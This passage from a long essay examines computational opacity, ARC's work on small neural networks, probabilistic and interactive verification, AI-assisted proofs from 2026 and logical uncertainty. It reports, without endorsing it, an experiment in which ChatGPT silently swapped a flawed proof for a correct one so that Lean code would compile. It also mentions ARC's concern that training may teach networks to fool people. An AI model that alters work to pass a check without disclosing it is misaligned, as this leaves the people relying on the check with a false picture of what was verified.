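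where $L$ is the pendulum's length and $g$ is the strength of gravity. A computer usually solves this in a great many small time steps. For small swings $\sin\theta$ is close to $\theta$, and replacing one with the other gives a formula that a student can check:

$$\theta(t) = \theta_0\cos\left(\sqrt{g/L}\;t\right).$$

San Pedro concludes that opacity comes in degrees, which vary with the agent, the time and the process, and that expert knowledge can sometimes eliminate it. The small-angle formula for a pendulum's period is only approximate. A pendulum that swings 10° to each side takes about 0.19% longer per full swing than the formula gives, so after roughly 260 swings the predicted position is at the opposite end from the actual one.

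San Pedro also considers the objection that experts only shift the opacity into their own judgement, which is hard to inspect. This seems wrong for the pendulum, where the approximation is easy to justify, but more plausible for climate models, where experts substitute simplified rules for processes too small to simulate. Humphreys had already accepted that an exact formula would remove a simulation's opacity. So "essential" opacity is a property of one way of finding an outcome, and people may be able to follow another.

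### Knowing every step without understanding

Beisbart thinks all these definitions leave something out. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every computation in a simulation and has checked that each is correct. She may know that a variable exceeded 1 at some step without grasping which earlier values caused this. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one of those values had been different.

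Beisbart defines opacity by how hard it is to know and understand why an outcome arose, judged for average scientists who have just built the simulation and run it for the first time. His example is a climate model called HadCM3, which gave a rise in average sea level of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Its users know the equations and the starting conditions, and they can test whether the program solves the equations properly. In that sense they know why the model gave 0.44 metres. But they can't work out what it would have given with a different treatment of clouds, or which change would have produced 0.32 metres instead.

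Scientists could change the treatment of clouds and run the model again. Beisbart replies that an inference that takes so much computing is still difficult. He cites about four hours of processor time for one simulated month, on one type of processor and at low resolution. At that rate, simulating the 110 years to 2100 would take about 220 days. Repeated runs can also train a scientist's intuition, but mostly for rough claims, such as that more of one thing leads to more of another.

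This definition is closer to what people usually mean by "opaque", but it makes opacity hard to separate from unpredictability. For Beisbart, understanding includes being able to work out easily what a slightly different starting point would lead to, which is a kind of prediction. He therefore counts simulations in the Game of Life as opaque, although its rules fit in two sentences. The version of Humphreys's definition based on checking by hand is better for separating opacity from unpredictability.

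In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) objects to the focus on agents. He argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning doesn't come from anyone's limits, so greater ability wouldn't remove it. This is hard to accept for a formal process with known rules and a known starting point, because an agent with unlimited time and memory could work out every step. The claim is more plausible when information is missing. If a program used random numbers and nobody saved them, even an unlimited agent might be unable to reconstruct the run.

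### Opacity and unpredictability

Opacity in the checking sense and unpredictability can occur separately or together:

| | People can predict the outcome without running the process | Nobody knows how to predict the outcome without running the process |
|---|---|---|
| **A person can check every step** | Position of a pendulum with small swings | Centre cell in row 50 of rule 30 |
| **No person can check every step** | Share of photographs that a large image classifier labels correctly | Exact sea-level rise in HadCM3 after a change to its treatment of clouds |

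The first 50 rows of rule 30 take 2,600 updates, which a patient person could do in a day or two.

ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has about 25 million weights and does about four billion multiplications for each photograph. A person doing one multiplication per second, eight hours a day, would need about 380 years to check a single answer. The network labels about 76% of the photographs in its standard test correctly. Someone who knows this figure, but none of the weights, can still predict that the network will label about 760 out of 1,000 new photographs correctly, give or take 30, if they come from the same source.

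The column a process belongs in can depend on the question. Rule 30, for example, changes columns when someone asks about the share of 1s instead of a single cell. Similarly, nobody can predict HadCM3's exact figure, but climate scientists would be surprised if a small change to the model's clouds turned a rise of 0.44 metres into a fall.

### Networks small enough to print on a page

Even small neural networks can be hard to understand, so the number of steps is not the whole problem. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to predict the behaviour of AI systems, has tested this on very small ones. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. Each performs a simple task that large language models can do easily. ARC has worked longest on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

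These networks read the list one number at a time and keep a running value in each of a few hidden units, starting at 0. At each step, a unit's new value is a weighted sum of the new number and all the units' old values, with negative results replaced by 0. After the last number, the network uses the units' final values to calculate a score for each position, and its answer is the position with the highest score.

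| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy | Did ARC understand it? | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Yes | 100% |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less | 99.99% |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No | 99% |

With two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller. ARC's hand-built version of the 10-weight network has two hidden units, $u$ and $v$. When it reads a number $x$, they become

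$$u_{\text{new}} = \max(0,\; x - u + v), \qquad v_{\text{new}} = \max(0,\; u - v - x).$$

At the end, the score for the first position is $u - v$ and the score for the second is $v - u$. Given 5 and then 3, the units' values are (5, 0) after the first number and (0, 2) after the second. The scores are −2 and 2, so the network correctly identifies the second number as smaller.

The trained network does almost the same thing with less tidy weights. ARC first rescales its units, which changes none of its answers, so that each new number enters $u$ with weight 1 and $v$ with weight −1. Suppose the first number, $a$, is positive. The units are then $(a, 0)$, and a second number $b$ turns them into

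$$u = \max(0,\; b - sa), \qquad v = \max(0,\; ta - b),$$

where the weights satisfy $0 < s \le 1 \le t$. The second position's score exceeds the first's by $D = qv - pu$, where $p$ and $q$ are positive. There are three cases:

- If $b$ is below $sa$, only $v$ is above 0. $D$ is positive, so the network picks $b$, which is correct.
- If $b$ is above $ta$, only $u$ is above 0. $D$ is negative, so the network picks $a$, which is also correct.
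- If $b$ is between $sa$ and $ta$, both units are above 0, and $D = (ps + qt)a - (p + q)b$.

Every near tie falls into the last case. To get them all right, the network would need $ps + qt$ to equal $p + q$ exactly, but training made them equal only to within about one part in 2,048 ($2^{11}$). If the first number is negative, the same three cases occur in mirror image.

The size of this mismatch gives the error rate. ARC draws both numbers independently from a normal distribution centred on 0. If we plot each pair as a point $(a, b)$, every direction from the origin is then equally likely. The network goes wrong only between the line $b = a$ and a line whose slope differs from 1 by about $2^{-11}$. Near a slope of 1, the angle in radians changes half as fast as the slope, so the angle between the lines is about $2^{-12}$. One such wedge contains positive pairs and another contains negative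 pairs. Their share of the full circle is

$$\frac{2 \times 2^{-12}}{2\pi} = \frac{1}{2\pi \times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000},$$

which is very close to the error rate that ARC measured.

### How ARC measures understanding

ARC treats an explanation of a network as a mechanistic estimate of its performance, deduced from the network's structure instead of from trial runs. Such an estimate can be very poor. For example, one could estimate that the 432-weight network is right 10% of the time because it chooses among ten positions. ARC therefore grades estimates in two ways.

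One way to judge an estimation method is to compare its average squared error with the error from running the network on random inputs, using the same amount of computing. For the 10-weight network, a handful of operations gave an estimate that would have taken tens of thousands of random runs to match. To check that a method wasn't just lucky with one network, ARC adds random noise to the weights and averages the squared error over many altered copies.

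The other method, *surprise accounting*, counts how many coincidences an explanation leaves unexplained. A check that had a one-in-two chance of coming out as it did adds one bit, and one that had a one-in-$2^{11}$ chance adds 11 bits. In the 10-weight network, ARC checked ten signs and four sizes (14 bits), four comparisons between coefficients (4 bits) and two near-equalities (22 bits), for a total of 40. The method also adds any remaining surprise about the network's accuracy, but here there was almost none. ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select it. ARC judges, without calculating it, that 40 bits plausibly meets this standard.

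Surprise accounting rules out explanations that list every case. The 10-weight network has only six combinations of signs and active units to check. The 432-weight network has 16 units and reads ten numbers, so its units could be on or off in $2^{160}$ combinations. Most of these never occur, but the number that do still grows exponentially with the number of steps. Checking them individually would soon take more bits than the weights contain.

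For the 32-weight network, ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every case. Its estimates were about as efficient as random runs, and ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network.

### The network with 432 weights

One run of the 432-weight network takes fewer than 3,000 multiplications, about as much work as 50 rows of rule 30. A person could check them all by hand, so the run isn't opaque by Durán and Formanek's definition. But checking them wouldn't show why the network is right 95.3% of the time. Beisbart's Susan would be in the same position, which is a strong argument that his definition covers something the others don't.

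ARC did work out what some of the units do. Two of them, which can be called $m$ and $r$, follow these rules almost exactly:

$$m_{\text{new}} = m + r, \qquad r_{\text{new}} = \max(0,\; x - m - r).$$

Given 3, 1 and 5, the pair goes from (0, 0) to (0, 3), then (3, 0), then (3, 2). The sum $m + r$ is always the largest number so far (or 0 if all have been negative), and $r$ is how much the latest number raised that sum.

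Other units use these two to track the largest number with one recent number left out. This is useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the second-largest becomes the maximum. ARC built a network by hand that does this for all ten positions and is right 99% of the time, but it needs 22 units, and the trained network has only 16. ARC's analysis covers five of those 16. Most of the other eleven have denser connections, and ARC couldn't match them to units in its own design. It also had no way to track the errors from its approximations.

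Greif describes the philosopher Florian Boge's distinction between not knowing how a model operates and not knowing what it represents. People can see every operation of the 432-weight network, but not what most of its units represent.

ARC challenged others to produce a mechanistic estimate of this network's accuracy as good as one from random runs, and readers of the forum LessWrong made some progress. One comment, *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*, gives a formula that fits four of the units closely ($R^2 = 0.992$). The formula uses the largest and second-largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. The commenter only partly understood how the weights produce this behaviour and had not looked at ten of the other units.

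Another reader, Martin Keane, found that the network is right every time if all but the two largest numbers are set to 0. Disabling almost any unit greatly reduced its accuracy. He then found that which units are on stays quite stable after a large number arrives, so he could treat long stretches of a run as a single linear calculation. When someone asked whether he could turn this into an estimate of the network's accuracy, he said he was getting close, but the analysis he later posted doesn't give one.

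ARC has had more success with untrained networks. In May 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* described a method that beats random runs on wide networks with random weights. Trained networks have structure that this method doesn't track. In a 2026 overview of its research, ARC said it did not fully understand any non-trivial problem about identifying such structure.

Even if this work succeeds, people might not understand these networks. ARC's *Competing with sampling* says the goal is an explanation that an algorithm can use to make estimates, while most interpretability research aims for a partial explanation that humans can understand. An explanation could do well on both of ARC's measures and still be as hard to read as the network's weights.

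### Trusting a process without following it

People rely on thermometers and doctors without following every step between the input and the answer. Durán and Formanek defend a similar attitude to simulations, which they call *computational reliabilism*. On this view, a belief based on a simulation's result is justified if the simulation is reliable, even if nobody has followed its steps. A simulation is reliable if it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of this can come from testing the program and comparing its results with the world, checking that the results hold when the assumptions change, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

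Beisbart objects to one part of this. Comparing results with the world shows whether a simulation describes its target well, but opacity in Durán and Formanek's sense concerns whether the result follows from the model. A result can match the world well because two mistakes cancel out. That matters less to someone who only wants good forecasts, as long as the mistakes keep cancelling.

A more serious objection is that a record of success is evidence only about conditions like those already met. Suppose a process passes all of $n$ independent random tests. If its failure rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1 - p)^n$, which is below 5% when $p$ is above about $3/n$. So 10,000 successes are good evidence of a failure rate below 3 in 10,000, but only for new cases that arise in the same way as the tests.

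For example, the 10-weight network has a 46% chance of making no mistakes on 10,000 random pairs. Suppose its owner then uses it to compare pairs of positive readings that always agree to within one part in 5,000. At such small differences, the network's small mismatch determines the answer, so it gives the same answer whichever reading is larger. If both orders are equally likely, it is wrong half the time. This weakness can be detected from the weights but not from the record.

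Rare failures are a problem even if conditions stay the same. ARC notes in its work on random networks that $N$ random runs give almost no evidence about events with a probability far below $1/N$. ARC's overview proposes never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen, because training optimises a network to look good to people and may even teach it to fool them, while nothing comparable has shaped most natural processes. This is too strict as a general rule, because random tests are good evidence about averages, as with ResNet-50.

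Language models are harder to explain from a record than image classifiers are. In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) worries that investigators will learn less from each failure when a language model is involved. Air-crash investigators can use flight recorders and wreckage to work back to a cause. When a language model contributes to a disaster, investigators may see what it wrote but be unable to tell which instructions or internal states led to it.

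In the comments on Schliesser's post, Kenny Easwaran suggests that much of this opacity is like that of human experts, whom people trust all the time. Another commenter replies that people are far more familiar with humans. A third, who works in operations research, adds that developers train an ordinary classifier to answer one question and measure how well it does, while users ask language models to solve problems that nobody trained them for. Companies can also change a model or the software around it without warning, so its past results may come from a different system.

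Defenders of computational reliabilism can answer that a past record is only one of their sources of evidence. Someone who tested near ties on the 10-weight network would find its weakness within a few dozen runs. But they would have to know which inputs to test, which is easy to work out when the task is to compare two numbers and much harder when a system accepts any text a person can type.

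## Results that can be checked without being followed

The owner of the 10-weight network had to guess which inputs would expose its weakness. Some computations can be checked without such a guess. The check catches any wrong answer, whatever its source, with a known probability and takes far less work than the original computation.

### Why checking can be cheaper than finding

Finding the factors of RSA-896 meant locating one pair among a vast number of candidates, but checking them only requires multiplying them. Computer scientists call information that makes a check quick, such as this pair, a *certificate*. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. The P versus NP problem is whether a computer can also answer all these questions in polynomial time. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems,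 and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each.

Some answers take little computation to check even without a certificate. The standard example is the product of two matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Each entry of the product $AB$ comes from multiplying a row of $A$ by a column of $B$, entry by entry, and adding up the results. If both matrices are 1,000 by 1,000, the product has a million entries and each needs 1,000 multiplications, so the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications.

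Suppose someone supplies a matrix $C$ and claims that it equals $AB$. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick test:

1. Toss a coin 1,000 times to make a column $r$ of random 0s and 1s.
2. Multiply $B$ by $r$, then multiply $A$ by the result.
3. Multiply $C$ by $r$ and compare the two columns.

Multiplying a matrix by a column takes a million multiplications, so one test takes three million and 20 tests take 60 million. If $C$ is right, the columns always agree. If $C$ is wrong, they may agree by luck. For example, take

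$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}.$$

The last entry of $C$ should be 50. With $r = (1, 1)$, the test compares (41, 93) with (41, 94) and finds the error. It misses the error with $r = (1, 0)$ because both vectors are then (19, 43).

The chance of a miss is at most one half. If $C$ is wrong, $AB - C$ has some entry $d$ that isn't 0, say in column $j$. In that row, the two columns differ by $d \times r_j$ plus terms that don't involve $r_j$. If the coin for $r_j$ is tossed last, heads and tails lead to differences that are $d$ apart, so at most one of them can be 0. The chance that twenty independent tests all miss is therefore at most $1/2^{20}$, which is less than one in a million.

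A neural network's 10,000 successes are little evidence of how it will perform on inputs of a new kind. Freivalds's guarantee, however, holds for every wrong $C$, because the only randomness is in the checker's coin tosses. The checker must toss the coins after receiving $C$, because someone who knew $r$ in advance could plant an error that the check would miss.

### Questioning a stronger prover

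Freivalds's checker works alone, but in 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and separately László Babai, asked what a checker could confirm by questioning someone more powerful. An *interactive proof* has a verifier, who can toss coins and do a polynomial amount of work, and a prover, who has unlimited computing power but may lie. An honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, but no prover can convince the verifier of a false one, except with a small probability.

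This makes it possible to check claims that have no known short certificate, such as the total of a formula over a huge number of cases. For a small example, let $g(x, y) = x + 2xy$. If $x$ and $y$ can each be 0 or 1, the four values of $g$ are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the total is 4. Suppose a dishonest prover claims the total is 5.

The verifier first asks for a formula in $x$ that gives the sum over both values of $y$. The true formula is $4x$, but the verifier will add the formula's values at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, and $4x$ gives 4 instead of the claimed 5. The prover therefore has to send a false formula, such as $5x$. The verifier then picks a random number, say $x = 7$. The false formula gives 35 and the true one 28, so the prover must now defend 35. Next the verifier asks for a formula in $y$ with $x$ fixed at 7. The true one is $7 + 14y$, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 28, so the prover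 sends $7 + 21y$ instead. The verifier picks $y = 3$, where the prover's formula gives 70, and rejects the claim because $g(7, 3) = 49$.

Two different straight lines meet at one point at most, so a prover who lies in one round must lie again in the next unless the verifier happens to pick that point, which is very unlikely when there are trillions of numbers to pick from. With 30 variables, the protocol takes 30 rounds and one evaluation of the formula, while adding up the total directly takes more than a billion evaluations.

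Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed this technique around 1990. Adi Shamir then used it to prove that a verifier can check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, including the PSPACE-complete problems in Huneman's argument about emergence. Someone given only the value of the centre cell in row one million of rule 30 probably has to run the automaton again to check it, but can avoid this by questioning whoever ran it. In a protocol that Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum published in 2008, the verifier's work grows roughly in proportion to the number of rows, while the work of rerunning the automaton grows with the square of that number.

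Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff also introduced zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a claim is true but reveal nothing else. Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson soon showed that, if secure encryption exists, every claim with a quickly checkable certificate has a zero-knowledge proof. A verifier can therefore be almost certain that a mathematical claim is true without learning why.

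### Whether a proof has to be surveyable

Philosophers had been arguing about that situation since Tymoczko's 1979 paper on the four-colour theorem. Tymoczko held that a proof convinces people, can be written in a formal language, and is *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can read it through and understand it. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof first shows that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one configuration from a long list, and then that no configuration on the list can occur in such a map. A computer did the second part, and nobody could survey its work.

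Tymoczko concluded that either the four-color theorem had no proof or the idea of a proof had changed to include computer experiments. He chose the second option, which meant that people know the theorem partly from experience, as they know results in physics. As an illustration, he imagined a community of Martian mathematicians that includes a genius called Simon. Everyone can follow Simon's early proofs. Later he announces results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to check, and the others start to accept "Simon says" as a justification.

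Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people find out whether they have a proof, not part of what a proof is. On this view, Appel and Haken used a new method of checking but did not change the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that proofs had always relied partly on experience, because anyone who does a long calculation on paper trusts their own reliability, and often other people's.

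Both replies are convincing about the concept of proof. Detlefsen and Luker's also fits proofs that rely little on computers. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries, fills some 15,000 pages across hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors, according to Scientific American. No single reader surveys all of that either. A formal proof differs from Simon's word because anyone who distrusts one checking program can write another and run it on the same file. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq, so people no longer had to trust Appel and Haken's own programs. Gonthier's proof could not restore the other benefit of surveying a proof, which is seeing why the theorem holds.

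### Three results from 2026

AI systems produced three famous results in 2026 that differ greatly in what people can do with them.

| Result | Length | How people checked it | What a reader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture (July) | Three formulas | By hand or with any algebra software | Truth at once, reasons within weeks |
| Singularities in the Navier–Stokes equations (September) | 166 pages, plus Lean code | By compiling the Lean code | Truth, and reasons that are hard to extract |
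| Riemann hypothesis (November) | 17 million lines of Lean | With several independent proof checkers | Truth, and so far few reasons |

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that turn three numbers $x, y, z$ into three others by polynomial formulas (or $n$ numbers into $n$ others). The Jacobian determinant, calculated from the derivatives of the formulas, measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a polynomial map always has a polynomial inverse if its determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a map that Claude had found. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives it in full:

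$$\begin{aligned} f_1 &= (1+xy)^3z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\\ f_2 &= y + 3x(1+xy)^2z + 3xy^2(4+3xy),\\ f_3 &= 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z. \end{aligned}$$

It sends the three points $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$, $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ to the same place, $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$, so it has no inverse. For the second point, for instance, $f_3 = 2 + \tfrac92 - \tfrac{13}{2} = 0$. The other thing to check is that the determinant is −2 everywhere. At $x = y = z = 1$ it is

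$$\begin{vmatrix}25&53&8\\54&64&12\\-7&-3&-1\end{vmatrix} = -2.$$

Getting −2 at one point proves little, but getting it at a randomly chosen point would be strong evidence that the determinant is always −2, for much the same reason as in Freivalds's test. The determinant is a polynomial of degree at most 14. If it were anything other than the constant −2, and someone picked each coordinate at random from a million numbers, the chance of getting −2 would be at most 14 in a million. Expanding the determinant in full shows for certain whether it is constant, and takes about an afternoon by hand.

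The mathematician Andrew Blumberg was too pessimistic when he said that the counterexample "tells us essentially nothing" (The Week, *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*). Van den Essen (2026), who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, asks in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* how anyone could have found the map without AI. He starts from the fact that no formula in an invertible map can be a product of simpler polynomials, and so takes $x + x^2y + x^3z$, which is $x(1 + xy + x^2z)$, as one of the three formulas. If two more formulas give the map a constant determinant, it must be a counterexample. He makes the simplest choice at each step, solves for the coefficients, and arrives at Alpöge's map with its variables rescaled. However, he already knew that one of Alpöge's formulas factors in this way.

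*Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) gives an even shorter explanation of how such a map can fail to have an inverse. A constant non-zero determinant makes the map one-to-one near each point. But the number of points that the map sends to a given target can still vary with the target, because some of those points can go to infinity as the target moves.

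The Navier–Stokes equations describe flowing fluids, and the Millennium problem asks whether they can break down. OpenAI announced in September that they can. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Few mathematicians doubted the result, because the accompanying Lean code compiled. Yet James Maynard of Oxford found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper doesn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones.

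A further problem is that the Lean code doesn't check the paper's own argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. In one lemma, the paper controls a function using four more derivatives than the result has, while the Lean version needs five. In another, both the bound and the method of proof differ. They conclude that the code is no evidence that the paper is right, but don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

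A small experiment by Bastounis and colleagues shows how this can happen. They gave ChatGPT a true statement, that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$, with a false proof that factors the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. At $x = 0$ that product is −1, while the polynomial is 1. They asked ChatGPT to turn the argument into a Lean proof that compiles. It used the correct factors, $(x+1)(x-1)^2$, without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. If the only test is whether the code compiles, a model can pass by repairing or replacing the argument instead of translating it. So someone who reads the Navier–Stokes paper for its reasons still has to check those reasons by hand.

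The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about where the zeta function equals zero, and it has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude in about six weeks, as Lean code and a four-page note rather than a full paper. In the note, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, he admitted that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran two independent checkers on the finished proof, and one accepted it in about 28 minutes and the other in just over three, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

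How hard a proof is to check therefore depends less on its length than on its form. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that in late November, mathematicians were still working through a rival draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who wrote it without AI and had shared it with colleagues months earlier. Its 900 pages are a tiny fraction of the length of Alpöge's code, but people have to read them to check the proof. Those who do will probably learn more per page than anyone can from the code.

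An explanation of why Alpöge's result holds may come later, as one did for the Jacobian conjecture. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had released a draft explanation of the methods by 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). But in December, International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) still cited Maynard as saying that no human fully understood the proof.

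### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean's core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. If the kernel works properly, any formal statement with an accepted proof follows from the axioms, however the proof was found. A model that often makes mistakes can therefore still produce a proof that deserves complete confidence.

Kernels can have bugs. In July 2026 someone used one to get Lean to accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report, according to skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The best protection is to use several checkers written by different people. Two of the checkers used for the Riemann hypothesis came with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups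 confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). An error would have to get past all of these programs, which is much less likely than a mistake surviving in a long paper that a few referees have read.

Someone must also check which assumptions the proof relies on. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and Sutherland found only the three standard ones behind Alpöge's main results. If an author had added the hypothesis itself as an axiom, it would have appeared in this list.

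People find it hardest to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant. Small conventions can change its meaning. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so a theorem about $a - b$ may not be about the ordinary difference. No checker can detect this, because the theorem is true as written. This was less of a risk for Alpöge's proof, because it used a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and had not been written to suit the proof. Sutherland also tested whether the result implied other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which is a good way to expose a faulty definition.

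It can be hard to tell whether a computer-checked proof answers the intended question. In October OpenAI announced a proof of the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Five outside physicists checked that about a million lines of Lean matched the problem, but they said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code proves only a weak form of existence. He quotes the official description of the Millennium problem, which accepts weak existence only if the solver also establishes certain other properties. If he has read the code correctly, the theorem is true but doesn't solve the Clay Institute's problem.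 More checking by computer can't resolve that dispute, and the same difficulty affects specifications for deployed systems.

A formalisation can also omit parts of its source. Lean flags a statement whose proof is missing, but not a statement that was never written down. A project on Reservoir (2026), an index of Lean packages, therefore compared its code clause by clause with all 775 numbered results in the three books it was formalising.

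People can overlook a missing proof for years. In the early 1980s mathematicians announced that the classification of finite simple groups was complete, although the part about quasithin groups rested on an unfinished manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap only in 2004, with a proof of more than 1,200 pages. Lean would not have accepted the theorem with that part missing. The episode supports Detlefsen and Luker, because mathematicians had been relying on one another's care much as Tymoczko thought they had begun to rely on machines.

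AI agents can now formalise mathematics on a similar scale. Axiom Math's agents turned the Stacks Project, an open reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebra, geometry and number theory, into some 16 million lines of Lean, according to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. People still have a lot to audit even when a formal proof is complete. The classification, for example, lists 18 infinite families and 26 exceptional groups, and a formal statement has to define each one correctly.

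### Asking authors to explain themselves

Once a computer can verify a proof, an author can publish it without understanding it. Terence Tao has warned that results may arrive faster than people can absorb them, and Timothy Gowers fears a vast literature that no human community understands, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

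STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying out a requirement that every submission to its 2027 meeting include a video in which at least one author explains the paper. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says this is because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them, and the organisers don't want speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own work. Authors may use AI in their research if they disclose it.

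According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes, show the author speaking, and cover the main ideas of the proof, the difficulties and how the authors overcame them. AI may help with the slides but can't give the talk. The organisers say they are mainly evaluating the paper, but reviewers may reject even a technically strong paper solely because of a poor talk.

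A video is no evidence that a theorem is true, and an author could rehearse an explanation that an AI model wrote. But a video is still harder to fake than a paper, because describing what was difficult about a proof requires some understanding of it. The rule would also exclude some correct and important work. Rousseau and Rudich, for example, had not read the Lean proof of their factoring theorem, so in October they could have explained what they had proved but not how the proof worked.

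## Probabilities for facts that are already determined

Most mathematicians would bet that the Riemann hypothesis is true, although nobody has proved it. Whether it is true is already determined, so their uncertainty comes from not having worked out the answer, not from chance. The same applies to anyone who guesses a distant cell of rule 30 or the next answer of a neural network. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of uncertainty, because it assigns probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what is already known.

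### Logical omniscience

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to be unsure what a computer will output. Someone may not know the input, for example because it depends on a coin toss they didn't see, and looking at the coin removes that doubt. Or they may know both the program and the input but not have worked out the result, such as whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even. This second kind of doubt is called *logical uncertainty*, and more thinking or computing removes it.

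The rules of probability require that if $A$ implies $B$, then $P(A) \le P(B)$. Let $B$ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In logic, "$A$ implies $B$" is false only when $A$ is true and $B$ is false. So if the digit is a 7, $1 + 1 = 2$ implies $B$, and anyone certain that $1 + 1 = 2$ has to be equally certain of $B$. If the digit isn't a 7, the same argument gives $B$ a probability of 0. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly give $B$ a probability of 10%, which breaks the rules either way. Philosophers call this demand *logical omniscience*. It assumes that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact at once, an assumption Turing rejected in 1950.

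The usual defence of the rules is Bruno de Finetti's argument that people whose probabilities break them will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose someone charges 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. If it is a 7, the seller is certain to lose 90 cents, because nothing can change π. Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit just by knowing a logical fact that the other person doesn't. The argument therefore implies that everyone who hasn't computed the digit is irrational, which is too harsh.

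In 1950, the statistician I. J. Good proposed weaker rules for people with limited time to reason. On his view, a probability can change through thinking alone, as a chess player's confidence changes while studying a position. A passage on the Chessprogramming wiki, apparently Good's own, treats a theorem as a game tree whose end points have "superficial" probabilities. Suppose there are two ways to prove a theorem. One needs two lemmas that look 90% and 60% likely, and the other needs two that look 80% and 70% likely. Scoring each approach by its less likely lemma favors the second and gives the theorem a probability of 70%. This method tends to overestimate an approach's chance of success, because both lemmas have to hold. If the lemmas are independent, the second approach has only a 56% chance of working.

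In 1967 Ian Hacking suggested that people should have to respect an implication only once they know it holds. This allows a probability of 10% for the digit of π, but it also allows 99%, because the weaker rules don't determine which probability someone should assign before they find the proof.

### A market in mathematical claims

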